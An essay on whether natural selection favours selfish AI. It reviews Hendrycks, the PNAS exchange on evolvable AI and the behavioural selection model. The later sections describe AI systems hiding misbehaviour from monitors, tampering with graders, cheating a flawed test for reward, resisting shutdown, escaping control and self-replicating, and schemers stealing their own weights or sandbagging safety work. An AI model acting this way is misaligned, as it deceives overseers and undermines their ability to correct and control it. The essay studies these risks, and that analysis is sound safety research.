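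**Kin selection** favours help between relatives. According to Hamilton's rule, it does so when their relatedness is greater than the cost to the helper divided by the benefit to the recipient. (Hendrycks writes this inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it.) Relatedness is the chance that two individuals share a gene by descent, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins. Exact copies of an AI would have a relatedness of 1, so kin selection would favour help between them whenever the benefit was greater than the cost. The relatedness between an AI and a person is about 0, so kin selection would not favour AIs helping people, however large the benefit. Hendrycks remarks that we are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and we would not want AIs to treat us as we treat cows.

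Kin selection spreads a disposition to help people only if the people who receive the help go on to produce more AIs with that disposition. Language models may take after us in many ways because they learn from human writing, but that general likeness is not enough for kin selection to favor helping us.

**Group selection** occurs when groups of helpers grow and divide faster than groups of non-helpers. In one simple model, group selection favours helping within the group if b/c is greater than 1 + n/m, where b is the benefit of helping, c is its cost, n is the maximum size of a group and m is the number of groups. The benefit must exceed 1.1 times the cost if there are 100 groups of ten, and 101 times the cost if there are ten groups of 1,000. A few large companies that each ran thousands of agents would be closer to the second case.

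Hendrycks himself objects that a group of AIs that includes people has to compete with groups that do not, and will lose unless the people contribute something. Group selection also makes relations between groups worse. Chimpanzees, for example, are often generous within their own troop and merciless towards other troops.

Hendrycks doubts that **moral reasoning** will make AIs kinder as they become more intelligent. He says that anyone who relies on this has to assume that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that AIs will act on them, and he doubts all three. An AI that discovered it should maximise total pleasure might replace us with digital minds that produce more pleasure from the same energy. One that followed Kant might refuse to lie to us or kill us, but take no interest in whether our lives went well. An AI might also know what is right and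 not do it, as people often do.

These are good reasons not to rely on moral reasoning for human survival, but they do not show that moral agents are less fit than others, which the second premise requires. Hendrycks has more hope for incentives, built-in consciences and institutions, though he expects selection to work against those too.

### When selection favours partly moral agents

Kin selection and group selection both work because helpers are more likely than other agents to meet helpers. The same can happen in a network, a case Hendrycks does not discuss. If agents deal only with their neighbours, helpers can survive in clusters as long as b/c exceeds the average number of neighbours.

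In *Homo Moralis* (2013), the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull made this into a general theory of which preferences survive. In their model, members of a large population meet in pairs, and each does whatever best satisfies its own preferences, which the other cannot see. Fitness depends on the resulting payoffs, regardless of what the agents wanted. A set of preferences is *evolutionarily stable* if a small number of newcomers with other preferences would always do worse.

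The preferences that stand out belong to an agent they call *homo moralis*. If the agent does x and its partner does y, the agent's utility is

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x)

- π(x, y) is the material payoff from doing x when the partner does y.
- π(x, x) is the payoff the agent would get if the partner did x as well.
- κ (kappa) is the weight on this second, moral term, between 0 and 1.

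An agent with κ = 0 is purely selfish, while an agent with κ = 1 does whatever would give the best result if everyone did it. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) gives a more intuitive interpretation of κ, in which the agent chooses as though each other agent would switch to its strategy with probability κ.

A prisoner's dilemma shows what difference the weight makes. These are the payoffs to the agent:

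| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 5 | 1 |

A selfish agent defects, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Suppose a partly moral agent faces a partner who cooperates. If it cooperates too, both terms are 3, so its utility is 3. If it defects, the selfish term is 5, but the moral term is 1, the payoff when both defect. Its utility is then 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ. Cooperation is better if 3 is greater than 5 − 4κ, so κ must be greater than one half.

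Against a partner who defects, cooperating gives 3κ and defecting gives 1, so the agent cooperates if κ is above one third. An agent with a κ of 0.6 therefore keeps cooperating with someone who exploits it every time. Unlike a reciprocator, it does not respond to how its partner has behaved, and it survives only if it seldom meets exploiters.

Alger and Weibull measure how often newcomers meet their own type with the *index of assortativity*, σ (sigma). It is the probability that a newcomer's partner is another newcomer of the same type when newcomers are very rare. If partners meet at random, σ is 0. For siblings who inherit their values from their parents, it is one half. If business partners learn their values at school, σ is the proportion who team up with a former schoolmate.

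Alger and Weibull's main result is that the stable weight on the moral term equals σ. To see why, suppose a few defectors enter a population of cooperators in the dilemma. A defector meets another defector with probability σ and gets 1, and otherwise it meets a cooperator and gets 5. Its average payoff is 5 − 4σ, while the cooperators get 3, so defectors fail if σ is above one half. The moral agent made the same calculation with κ in place of σ. An agent whose κ equals σ therefore already does, in effect, what a successful newcomer would do.

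The threshold of one half assumes that agents either always cooperate or always defect. The working paper of *Homo Moralis* (2012) also lets them choose at random between the two. With these payoffs, cooperation begins at a weight of one quarter and becomes complete only at two thirds. At one half, agents cooperate two thirds of the time. Occasional defection is harder to prevent than constant defection. If σ is 0.55, a newcomer that always defects in a population of full cooperators earns 2.8, but one that defects a tenth of the time earns about 3.03, more than the cooperators' 3.

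The second premise is therefore false as a general law. It holds when partners meet at random and cannot see each other's preferences, because σ is then 0 and selfishness is stable. But if σ is positive and agents' payoffs depend on what their partners do, Alger and Weibull find that selection usually works against pure selfishness. Their theorem has technical conditions, mainly that agents have a single best response. Selfish agents also did badly in every setting of *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), a simulation with language models.

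The result also depends on preferences being hidden. Earlier work that Alger and Weibull review found that when partners can see each other's preferences, selection usually favours something other than selfishness even with random matching, because a known commitment changes how others behave. The agent that never breaks the law has fewer options than its rival, but the rival's extra options are an advantage only if nobody else reacts to them. A bank that could inspect both agents, and would be liable for their crimes, might refuse to hire the one that merely avoids getting caught.

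### Moral towards copies, selfish towards people

Copies of one AI model seem like an ideal case for this theory because they can have exactly the same preferences. Alger and Weibull do not discuss AI, so what follows is an inference from their model.

Suppose an agent's owner builds whole teams from one model, so 70 per cent of the agent's dealings are with copies of itself and the rest are with agents from the wider market. By the same calculation as for schoolmates, σ is 0.7, which is above two thirds, so agents that always cooperated would be stable in the dilemma above. In dealings with people, however, an agent with unusual values is no more likely than any other agent to meet a person who shares them, so σ and the stable weight on the moral term are both about 0.

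An agent can have both weights at once. Alger and Weibull say that selection adjusts the weight separately for each kind of interaction, so someone who deals with relatives at home and strangers in a market will tend to be highly moral at home and quite selfish in the market. On this reasoning, copies of a model would treat each other as family and people as strangers in a market. Hendrycks predicts roughly the same behaviour, though here the prediction follows from a theory in which selection often favours morality.

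Carl Shulman (2010) similarly argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that selection among software copies of human brains would favour groups whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group, much as social insects do. He made the same case for AI in a talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. He thought such groups might be more likely to override human values, but that their internal discipline could also help solve global coordination problems.

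Agents that choose their own partners may be even more exclusive. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that when preferences are hidden, only a strong preference for one's own type, which the paper calls parochialism, can prevail. Without it, agents don't have enough incentive to look for each other.

The inference has several weak points. Having many copies of a model is not enough to raise σ. If a million copies trade in an open market where they meet all kinds of agents at random, σ is 0 and they have no reason to be moral even to each other. The inference also assumes that agents can tell copies from people. If they could not, and 70 per cent of their dealings were with copies and the rest with people, a single weight of 0.7 would apply to both, and people would share in the cooperation. People might also share in it if training produced general habits that agents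 could not easily switch off.

The theory also fits dealings between AIs and people less well than dealings between copies. It assumes that both partners come from the same population and face the same choices, and Alger and Weibull leave interactions between unequal parties as an open question. An agent with a moral weight of 0 is selfish but not necessarily hostile, so as a seller it would still deliver the goods if that is how it gets paid.

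### What people can offer in return

The inference leaves out people's influence over which agents get copied. Lo and Zhao (2026) model that influence in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. In the model, each AI instance can put all its resources into making more instances or use a fraction c of them on a service to people. Lo and Zhao call the second choice aligned, though, like Hendrycks, they are describing behaviour. People may reward an instance, and they may restore it after a failure that hits its whole lineage.

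In this model, selection favours helpfulness only if people direct rewards and repairs to the agents that helped, which is called *targeting*. It is not enough for AIs to depend on people. Suppose that helpful agents make humanity richer, and richer people buy more computers for AI. Agents that didn't help would get the computers too, and they would have given up nothing to help, so they would still spread faster. If people support helpful instances with probability s and unhelpful ones with probability 1 − s, the difference is r = 2s − 1. When people judge no better than chance, s is 1/2, r is 0, and selection favours no help at all.

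If rB is at least c, selection favours agents that always help. Here B is the reward as a fraction of what an instance normally earns, c is the fraction of its resources that helping uses, and r measures how accurately people target the reward. Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule, with accurate targeting in place of relatedness. Selection can therefore favour AIs that help people, who are not their relatives, if people are good enough at telling which AIs have helped them. For example, if helping uses a tenth of an agent's resources and people are right 80 per cent of the time about which agents helped, r is 0.6 and the reward has to be at least a sixth of normal earnings.

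Customers already do some of this selection when they pay for good service and cancel bad service. But they reward agents that are good for customers, so an agent that served its client by cheating somebody else would collect the same fee, or perhaps a larger one.

Lo and Zhao find that help can survive even if the rewards do not cover its cost, because it works as insurance. Instances of one model share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can disable them all. (They mention that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on one mathematical problem in September 2026.) If people restore the helpful ones first, a lineage that does some helping recovers better than one that does none. With no rewards at all, the share of helpful actions that selection favours is

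p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is greater than one. Here p is the chance of such a failure in each generation, and h_A/h_H is the lineage's capacity to restore itself relative to what people can provide.

If failures occur in 2 per cent of generations and helping uses a tenth of an agent's resources, the first term is 0.2. Only a fifth of actions are then helpful, even if people always judge correctly and the AIs cannot repair themselves. If people judge correctly 90 per cent of the time, the share drops to about 8 per cent, and it is zero if their accuracy is below roughly 86 per cent. With perfect judgement, the share reaches zero once the AIs can restore about a fifth as much as people can.

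This agrees with Hendrycks's claim that reciprocity protects people only while AIs need them. In this example, the protection ends well before AIs are independent. It might last longer if the rewards were larger or helping were less of a burden on the AIs. But reciprocity also requires people to check which agents have been helpful. Checking takes effort, while everyone benefits from helpful AI, including those who never check. Lo and Zhao find that when the benefits are shared equally, selection among people favours those who leave the checking to others.

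## Human breeding of AI systems versus selection without a breeder

People who check which agents have been helpful and run more copies of them are doing roughly what farmers do when they breed cattle. In *breeding*, people set the criteria and control which systems get copied, whereas in *selection without a breeder*, systems spread by their own success and nobody controls the copying. Hendrycks counts both as natural selection, which is correct under Lewontin's three conditions. His critics reply that selection produced both wolves and sheepdogs, but only sheepdogs obey people.

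### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich give the fullest version of this objection in *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025). They start from Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian space*, which places a population along several scales, such as how faithfully its members copy themselves, how smoothly fitness changes as the design changes, and how much success depends on a member's own features rather than on luck. Some populations are clear cases of Darwinian evolution. Others are marginal, such as empires, which grow or shrink according to their strengths but have no clear offspring, and most computer viruses, which reproduce without mutating.

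Boudry and Friederich think AI is a marginal case of natural selection. Developers borrow from their competitors, so a new system inherits from many lines at once and selection acts less strongly on any one of them. New systems also tend to arrive in large leaps rather than small steps. The reason they stress most is that people direct the process with foresight. People can control both which variants appear and which get copied. Control over copying matters more, because a breeder who works with purely random mutations can still breed only the animals he likes.

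Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing definitions halfway through his argument. They say he starts with the minimal definition, under which dog breeding is natural selection, and ends with conclusions that hold only when nobody is choosing. Hendrycks mentions the distinction between breeding and selection without a breeder in an appendix, but sets it aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree about the biology but argue that the distinction matters a great deal for predicting what the animals will be like.

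For centuries people killed dogs that attacked them, or at least kept them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. Such animals are domesticated because people control their reproduction. House cats barely meet this definition, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems meet it easily because people control how new models are made. GPT-5, for example, did not emerge from competition among slightly different copies of GPT-4.

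People have bred dogs to fight, and Boudry and Friederich admit that an AI bred by an army to kill would be just as domesticated as a polite chatbot. If domesticated doesn't mean safe, the reassurance has to come from the traits people want AI to have, because breeding only produces those traits.

### What people select for

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that people select AI for usefulness, keeping the tools that serve their goals and dropping the others. Training speeds up this selection, because developers adjust a model according to which of its answers people like. Heylighen concludes that this pressure makes AI submissive, even sycophantic, which is the opposite of selfish. He worries more about chatbots that agree with unstable users until those users become psychotic or kill themselves than about selfish AI.

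Heylighen also has a theory of why AI lacks drives of its own. A living thing has to keep feeding and repairing itself or it dies, so evolution has given it internal tests that stand in for natural selection. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. A language model has no such tests, and if the power fails, it stops and the data centre's staff fix the problem. Heylighen therefore concludes that AI has acquired preferences but no inherent values. Boudry makes a similar distinction between the fixed drives of evolved creatures and the narrow, temporary goals of software, which sits idle when nobody asks it anything.

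In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, a November essay in his newsletter, Drexler (2025) traces the fear of AI drives to a biased sample. Every intelligence people have known so far evolved biologically, and this has shaped their intuitions about intelligence in general. AI has a different origin, he argues, so our default expectations of it should be different too.

This all seems right about where current models come from, but it is less convincing about what usefulness will require. A company that leaves an agent in charge of a service for months may want it to notice a failing server and move itself to another one. The company would then be breeding for self-maintenance because it is useful. Sycophancy already spreads because it pleases people, although few of them would ask for it.

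People may also care more about results than about conduct. *Alignment by Socialization* describes a lineage that keeps good conduct in only one copy out of twenty. People bred this lineage, and they rewarded good conduct one time in twenty.

The economist Tyler Cowen wanted Hendrycks to put human preferences like these into a formal model. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he complained that Hendrycks drew extreme conclusions from verbal arguments when he could have used the many models in biology and economics. Cowen wanted the model to assume, among other things, that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He doubted that many people want a ruthless assistant, since few look for ruthless employees.

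Cowen also assumes that people can use *principal-agent contracts*, which economists study as a way to pay someone whose effort the employer cannot observe. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the employer can charge it a fixed fee and let it keep everything it earns above that, which gives it a full incentive to work well. An agent that dislikes risk will want a safer deal and shirk somewhat, but it will still do a fair amount of work. If AIs shirked completely, people might stop investing in them.

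The fixed fee works only if the agent has something to lose. An AI that owns nothing cannot pay the fee after a bad year, so it keeps the winnings from a gamble while its employer bears the losses. The contract also assumes that the AI wants what the employer is offering, which is partly what is in dispute. Cowen's assumption about pleasing people holds up better, and Lo and Zhao have since formalised it in a model of rewards and repairs. They concluded that human favour can select for helpful AI, but only under conditions that may not last.

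### Breeding under competition

Hendrycks responds to the comparison with breeding by arguing that competition leaves the breeders little choice. Boudry and Friederich counter with the examples of aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and an airline that neglects it can be ruined. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power is now among the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced, although critics once predicted that rival suppliers would cut corners on reactors.

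Airline passengers have good reason to pay for safety because a crash can kill them. A company whose AI agent harms strangers may never suffer from that harm. Nuclear power is closer to the AI case, because a reactor accident hurts people who never chose the supplier, but its safety came with regulation so strict that some analysts think it has held the industry back. The two examples show that competition is compatible with safety when buyers, courts or regulators insist on it, but not what happens when nobody does.

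Boudry and Friederich discuss two ways in which AI is harder to regulate than reactors. The first is that AI has far more uses, so regulators cannot list every way it might fail. The two argue that more uses bring more tests and more selection pressures, none of which obviously rewards selfishness. The second is that AI's makers don't understand how it works inside. Boudry and Friederich point out that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Farmers did get some unpleasant surprises, such as potato varieties that turned poisonous, but they still chose which plants and animals to breed.

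### The PNAS exchange on intelligence and control

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warn of AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve. They call breeding the "breeder scenario" and selection without a breeder the "ecosystem scenario", so they accept the distinction that Boudry and Friederich drew, but they don't find it very reassuring.

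Boudry answered them at length in an essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and then in a letter to the journal in July. Quillette published a version of the essay in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*.

The biologists mainly object to the comparison with farm animals because farmers select for traits such as milk, fur and the size of corn stalks, which don't affect who is in charge. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people can control other species largely because people are cleverer. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, while selection for intelligence will make AI more able and more likely to deceive people and escape.

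Boudry replies that ability does not bring a wish to dominate. Programmers have improved chess computers for decades, and the machines now easily beat every grandmaster but are no harder to switch off. In his view, a desire for self-preservation has to come from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess computers are a good counterexample to the claim that AI systems are "more likely to escape", but a poor one to the claim that they are "more able to". A chess program knows nothing about the world outside the board, whereas Boudry and Friederich expect developers to build systems that understand their own situation, because such systems are more useful. Boudry's reply also does not address instrumental convergence, which he considers weak and speculative. If instrumental convergence is right, an AI could resist being switched off without either of his two sources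 of desire.

The biologists' point requires only that cognitive ability correlate with skill at evading oversight, not that AI systems desire to dominate. Suppose that correlation is 0.5 across variants. If copying is exact and the relation is roughly linear, breeders who raise average ability by one standard deviation also unintentionally raise average skill at evasion by half a standard deviation. They could cancel this increase by also rejecting the variants that are best at evasion, as dog breeders rejected biters, but only as long as they could identify those variants.

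### Many breeders instead of one

Müller and his colleagues also say that Boudry and Friederich assume centralised control. To the biologists, AI development looks more like ecology than animal breeding, because anyone can copy and modify an open model, and the people who do so want different things. A company may select for docility, but a platform that uses its model may select for engagement or for evading filters, and an attacker may select for offensive skill.

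Boudry thinks the selection of AI by many different people looks exactly like husbandry. Thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs without central direction, often without a plan, and they produced different breeds because they wanted different things. He therefore expects that having many breeders makes AI less likely to converge everywhere on one selfish type. If some of them breed AI that hooks its users, he would blame those breeders rather than evolution, just as we blame tobacco companies for cigarettes.

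This works for traits on which breeders disagree, but they may all want agents that are cheap, capable and hard to interrupt, and on those traits their choices add up. Diversity among breeders also gives little protection if one bad breed is enough to cause harm. If a thousand breeders each have an independent 0.1 per cent chance per year of releasing something that copies itself, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will do so in a given year. Boudry may be right that the resulting harm would start with a human decision, but that settles who is responsible, while the biologists were asking how likely the harm is.

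Boudry and Friederich treat borrowing between lines of descent as a reason to call AI less Darwinian, but such borrowing can also make evolution more dangerous. Bacteria borrow genes from unrelated bacteria, which helps them become resistant to antibiotics sooner. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes the biologists' concern that an AI could likewise work out which functions it needs to survive and copy itself, and then find code that supplies them.

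### Judging systems by outward behaviour

The main objection in *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, PNAS, 2 July 2026) is that breeding can go wrong even when people fully control it. Breeders of a very complex AI can judge it only by its *phenotype*, the behavior they observe, so they may miss rare, catastrophic failures. A trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes this worse.

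If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its developers can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about three times in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that rate allows up to about 300 failures a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developers would need about three million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use.

Still, breeders can miss a rare failure without selecting for it. A fault that never shows up in tests and doesn't help a system get copied spreads or disappears by luck, like any neutral trait. The reply shows that breeders can let faults through by accident. It would show that breeding makes AI selfish only if the hidden trait also helped systems pass the tests or win customers.

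Boudry and Friederich consider whether an agent that understands how people select AI might deceive them by hiding its selfishness. They object that this explanation is circular, because the agent has to be selfish already. They add that natural selection would be responsible for the selfishness only if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last and developers never noticed the trend and selected against it.

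The objection that the argument is circular seems mistaken. An AI that wanted digits of pi would also have a reason to hide that goal from developers who wanted diamonds, so the scenario requires only a goal that people would reject. The demand for many generations is fair if the question is whether evolution is responsible. But it relies on the assumption that developers get honest systems by selecting against the deception they notice.

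Boudry argues that language models produce deceptive text mainly because they continue whatever story they are given, and that companies retrain models when they find deception, so deception lowers fitness. He calls this domestication working as it should. Yet Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning, and under strong pressure the models learned to conceal it. They also cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their activity understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems, which is hard to describe as continuing a story.

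In Lo and Zhao's model, people act as the breeder by restricting the AI systems they judge to be selfish. They judge imperfectly, so a system can comply, pretend to comply or evade control. Selection favors honest compliance only if the penalty is neither too weak nor too strong.

A penalty for selfishness can be too strong, as an invented example shows. Suppose honest systems give up 10 units of earnings to help people, and inspectors wrongly punish them 10 per cent of the time. Openly selfish systems give up nothing but are punished 60 per cent of the time. Impostors spend 14 units on looking good and are punished only 2 per cent of the time. Honest systems then do best when the penalty is between 20 and 50 units. Openly selfish systems do best below that range, and impostors do best above it because their lower risk of punishment saves them more than the extra 4 units they spend.

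### Escape and resistance to control

The biologists' best-known comparison is with antibiotics. Widespread use of antibiotics promotes resistance because the bacteria least affected by the drugs survive and reproduce. Müller and his colleagues argue that any attempt to control evolving AI will likewise favour systems that evade it, unless the control is perfect.

Suppose a control measure removes 90 per cent of ordinary copies but only 50 per cent of resistant ones, and that one copy in 100 is resistant at the start. The resistant share is about 5 per cent after one round, 20 per cent after two and 56 per cent after three. If no survivors reproduce, however, the measure has by then removed 99.8 per cent of the population. Resistance becomes a problem when survivors multiply between rounds, as with infections. This is why the biologists emphasize reproduction, which they want under "absolute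 and complete" central human control.

Boudry accepts the comparison for AI that has already escaped and agrees that such systems would probably be very hard to eliminate. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without a true catastrophe. Defenders would have obedient AIs to help them hunt the escaped ones.

One of his readers added that feral dogs, which descend from animals that people bred, still wag their tails, so escaped AI might keep much of its docility too. It might for a while, but Lo and Zhao find that alignment created by human control gradually erodes once the control ends, unless people's rewards keep favouring it. How long this takes depends on how much faster less docile copies multiply. If one escaped copy in 10,000 lacks docility and therefore multiplies 10 per cent faster per round, its descendants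 make up half the population after about 97 rounds. That many generations of dogs would take a couple of centuries, but software could get through them in a few months or less.

### When AI systems do the breeding

AI could also escape human control without evolving by natural selection. Boudry and Friederich point out that a self-improving AI would choose its own successors, with more foresight than any human breeder. They see no reason why a superintelligence would submit to natural selection, the clumsy process that produced animals, and they suggest that this process may be becoming less important on Earth as intelligence grows.

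Selection without a breeder could plausibly end if a single AI with no rivals planned its own descendants. If there are many AIs, each may plan its own descendants carefully, but nobody plans the population. The AIs whose plans produce more descendants become more common, so selection without a breeder continues.

Foresight also depends on having the right target. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three kinds of evolution after a change in the environment. In the Darwinian kind, inherited behaviour is fixed and better variants spread. In the Lamarckian kind, individuals also pass on what they learn. In the agent-directed kind, individuals generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. When learning works well enough, agent-directed evolution adapts fastest and Darwinian evolution slowest.

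But if the evaluation is wrong, more search only gets the population to the wrong behaviour sooner. In their model, as in *Alignment by Socialization*, a lineage grows fastest if it splits its members between two actions in proportion to how often each succeeds. Suppose each succeeds half the time, but the evaluator believes the first succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A lineage that follows the evaluator perfectly typically grows each generation by a factor of √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3, times the number of offspring, compared with 0.5 times for the best lineage. Its growth factor is therefore 40 per cent lower than the best lineage's, although its measured performance looks excellent.

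Lo and Zhao note that natural selection can correct such an error, though perhaps slowly, because it acts on actual outcomes. But it favours whatever gets copied, which may not be what people wanted from the evaluator.

### Measurable thresholds

Another letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accepts the line between breeding and ecosystems but objects that a regulator could not apply it. Shweta Rana and Harpreet Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment", which would ask whether a system could become a lineage. It would check five properties:

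- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances on its own;
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions;
- whether it has ways to vary, such as rewriting or fine-tuning itself;
- whether anything selects among the variants, such as benchmarks, user engagement or success at avoiding detection;
- whether it can reach the outside world through browsers, cloud computers, robots or institutions.

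Developers of high-impact agents would keep records of descent, like a pedigree, covering prompts, memories, tools and merged models. Before release, they would have to ensure that an agent could not acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself unsupervised, give each variant a signature they could revoke, and test that it still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar conditions.

The records would be valuable whoever is right, because they would supply much of the data needed to apply the Price equation, which nobody has for most deployed agents. The thresholds need more work. Benchmarks and market performance count as selection pressures, so nearly every commercial agent is under selection pressure, and many already have persistent memory and a browser. Control over copying is what separates breeding from selection without a breeder. Rana and Singh don't say how much unsupervised copying is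 too much, although their release conditions suggest they would allow none.

### What both sides accept

Nobody in this exchange defends selection without a breeder. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems left to compete and reproduce without supervision for many generations would probably come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry would ban self-replicating agents, but he expects some to get loose one day anyway, by accident or through malice. According to Open Forum, the biologists recognise that catastrophe is less likely while people keep a breeder's control over AI systems.

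Boudry disagrees with Müller and colleagues about how close the danger is. Boudry's letter called the biologists' assessment overstated. Even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program whose coding agents rewrite themselves, people set the tests that decide which agents reproduce. Müller and colleagues answer that models have already copied themselves without permission in experiments, which is not evolution but could allow it to start. They also cite the precautionary principle and their own "intuition", which agrees with Hendrycks's. The experiments are the better argument, because precaution is a reason to act before the probability is known, not evidence that the probability is higher.

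They also disagree about whether breeding is dangerous while it lasts. The biologists think that selecting for intelligence, judged by outward behaviour, can undermine the breeder's control. Boudry thinks that breeders who want docile AI will mostly get it. Hendrycks goes further than the biologists and argues that market competition is already the dangerous kind of selection.

Finally, Boudry and the biologists disagree about how bad an escape would be. Boudry expects a long nuisance, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The biologists fear for human society. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, an efficient self-replicating system would sooner or later divert resources that people need to live. Parasites spare their hosts partly because they depend on them, and Lo and Zhao get a similar result. In their model, AI that cannot restore itself without people never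 drives the human population to zero, while AI that can grow without people may do so. Boudry notes that humans hunted several large species to extinction, and those species were competitors or food, not hosts. He replies that escaped AI, unlike those early hunters, would face other AI that was still on our side.

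## Why selection on behaviour leaves values partly open

Breeders, customers and rival firms respond to an AI's values only as far as those values show in its behaviour. Selection can therefore favour one value over another only if the two lead to different behaviour under the conditions in which selection takes place. For example, competition can remove a value that makes an agent wasteful today, but it doesn't change the balance between two values that both make an agent thrifty.

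### Three agents with one strategy

Three hypothetical AI agents each run a business. One wants only to grow, another wants as many paperclips as possible to exist in the end, and the third wants people in the far future to live well. All three are patient and plan well, so they reinvest everything they earn, protect their hardware and copy themselves whenever that is profitable, because a large fortune later will buy more paperclips, or more welfare, than a small one now. If they start at the same size and each grows by 20 per cent a round, then after 50 rounds each is about 9,100 times its original size and still holds a third of the total. Because they all grow at the same rate, the covariance between values and fitness is zero throughout.

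The three agents start to behave differently once their rivals have gone and they no longer have to expand to stay safe. The paperclip agent then turns its factories over to paperclips, the welfare agent builds hospitals, and the growth agent keeps expanding. By then, the competition that might have selected between them is over. If the competition never ends, all three keep expanding, and it hardly matters to anyone else which one is in charge.

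The same thing happens in a larger population. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 agents waste their resources. Of the 1,000 that reinvest, 10 want growth itself, 890 want paperclips or something equally odd, and 100 want human welfare. Competition eventually removes the 9,000, which drastically changes how the population behaves. But apart from drift, the three groups of survivors stay in the same proportions. The final mix of values depends on whatever produced those 1,000 agents, such as the developers' intentions, quirks of training or luck.

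Patience alone doesn't guarantee an exact tie, though, because a welfare agent that minds harming people today will turn down some profitable deals that the paperclip agent accepts. To keep pace, it has to treat living people exactly as the paperclip agent does, in the hope of helping their descendants. So competition may well remove the kind of concern for people that most of us would want an AI to have, even if it leaves in place a concern that doesn't disadvantage the agent until the end.

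### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, apply the same reasoning to training. In their model, *cognitive patterns* compete with each other. These are computations inside a single AI that affect its actions. A pattern's influence is roughly how much the AI's actions would change without it. In reinforcement learning, developers score the AI's actions, and the training algorithm strengthens the patterns that led to high scores. A pattern is fit if it leads to behaviour that increases its own influence.

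A pattern can be as simple as a reflex that makes a robot grab any rubbish it sees. A *motivation* is a pattern that pushes the AI towards actions it expects to bring about some outcome X. Mallen and Shlegeris use the word to predict behaviour, without claiming that anything inside the AI resembles a desire. Even a tendency to close every bracket in a piece of code counts, so many motivations are much simpler than terminal values.

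Their main example is an AI that learns to write code. They draw its training as a graph of causes and effects, which runs as follows:

1. The AI writes some code.
2. The code passes some of the developers' tests, and a separate *reward model* gives it a mark.
3. The tests passed and the mark add up to the reward for that *episode*, here one attempt at a task.
4. Training strengthens the patterns that led to a high reward.
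5. Those patterns have influence through *deployment*, the period when the AI does real work.
6. That influence has further effects, such as long-term power and whatever power can buy.

To judge a pattern's fitness, one works out what it would make the AI do, then follows the arrows on the graph from those actions to influence in deployment. If the pattern is a motivation, one can instead start by finding what the AI wants on the graph. For example, an AI that wants paperclips in the long run needs influence to get them. If it is competent, it will act so as to be deployed, and one can predict this without working out its exact actions.

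Sometimes a motivation's fitness depends on what the AI is able to do. Suppose an AI wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If it can edit the file, it does so, but the edit earns no reward because the training algorithm uses the real reward, not the logged number. If it can't edit the file, it has to write code that scores well, which makes the motivation fit.

The motivation that developers intended may not be the fittest. Suppose a task's reward is the number of tests passed, out of ten, plus up to five marks from a reward model. One test is mistaken, and only wrong code passes it. An AI that writes the code its developers want passes nine tests and gets four marks, for a reward of 13. An AI that cheats on the bad test and adds comments that the reward model scores highly passes all ten and gets five marks, for a reward of 15. Developers could correct the test. Or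 they could use *inoculation prompting*, which here means telling the AI during training to pass every test, including the wrong ones. An obedient AI then gets 14, and cheating on the bad test no longer conflicts with obedience.

### Three kinds of motivation that earn the same reward

Mallen and Shlegeris identify three families of motivation that could all earn the full 15.

A *fitness-seeker* terminally wants influence in deployment, or something that directly causes it. The best-known kind is a reward-seeker, which wants the reward itself.

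A *schemer* seeks influence only as a means to something else, such as paperclips. The paperclip agent and the welfare agent are both schemers, because the definition depends on why an agent seeks influence, whether or not its final goal is good. Schemers may get slightly less than the maximum influence. An AI that cares about paperclips might risk its deployment by stealing a copy of its own weights, bargaining with its developers or doing deliberately poor work on safety research. It might also mistake a trap for a real opportunity and lose its influence when the developers retrain it.

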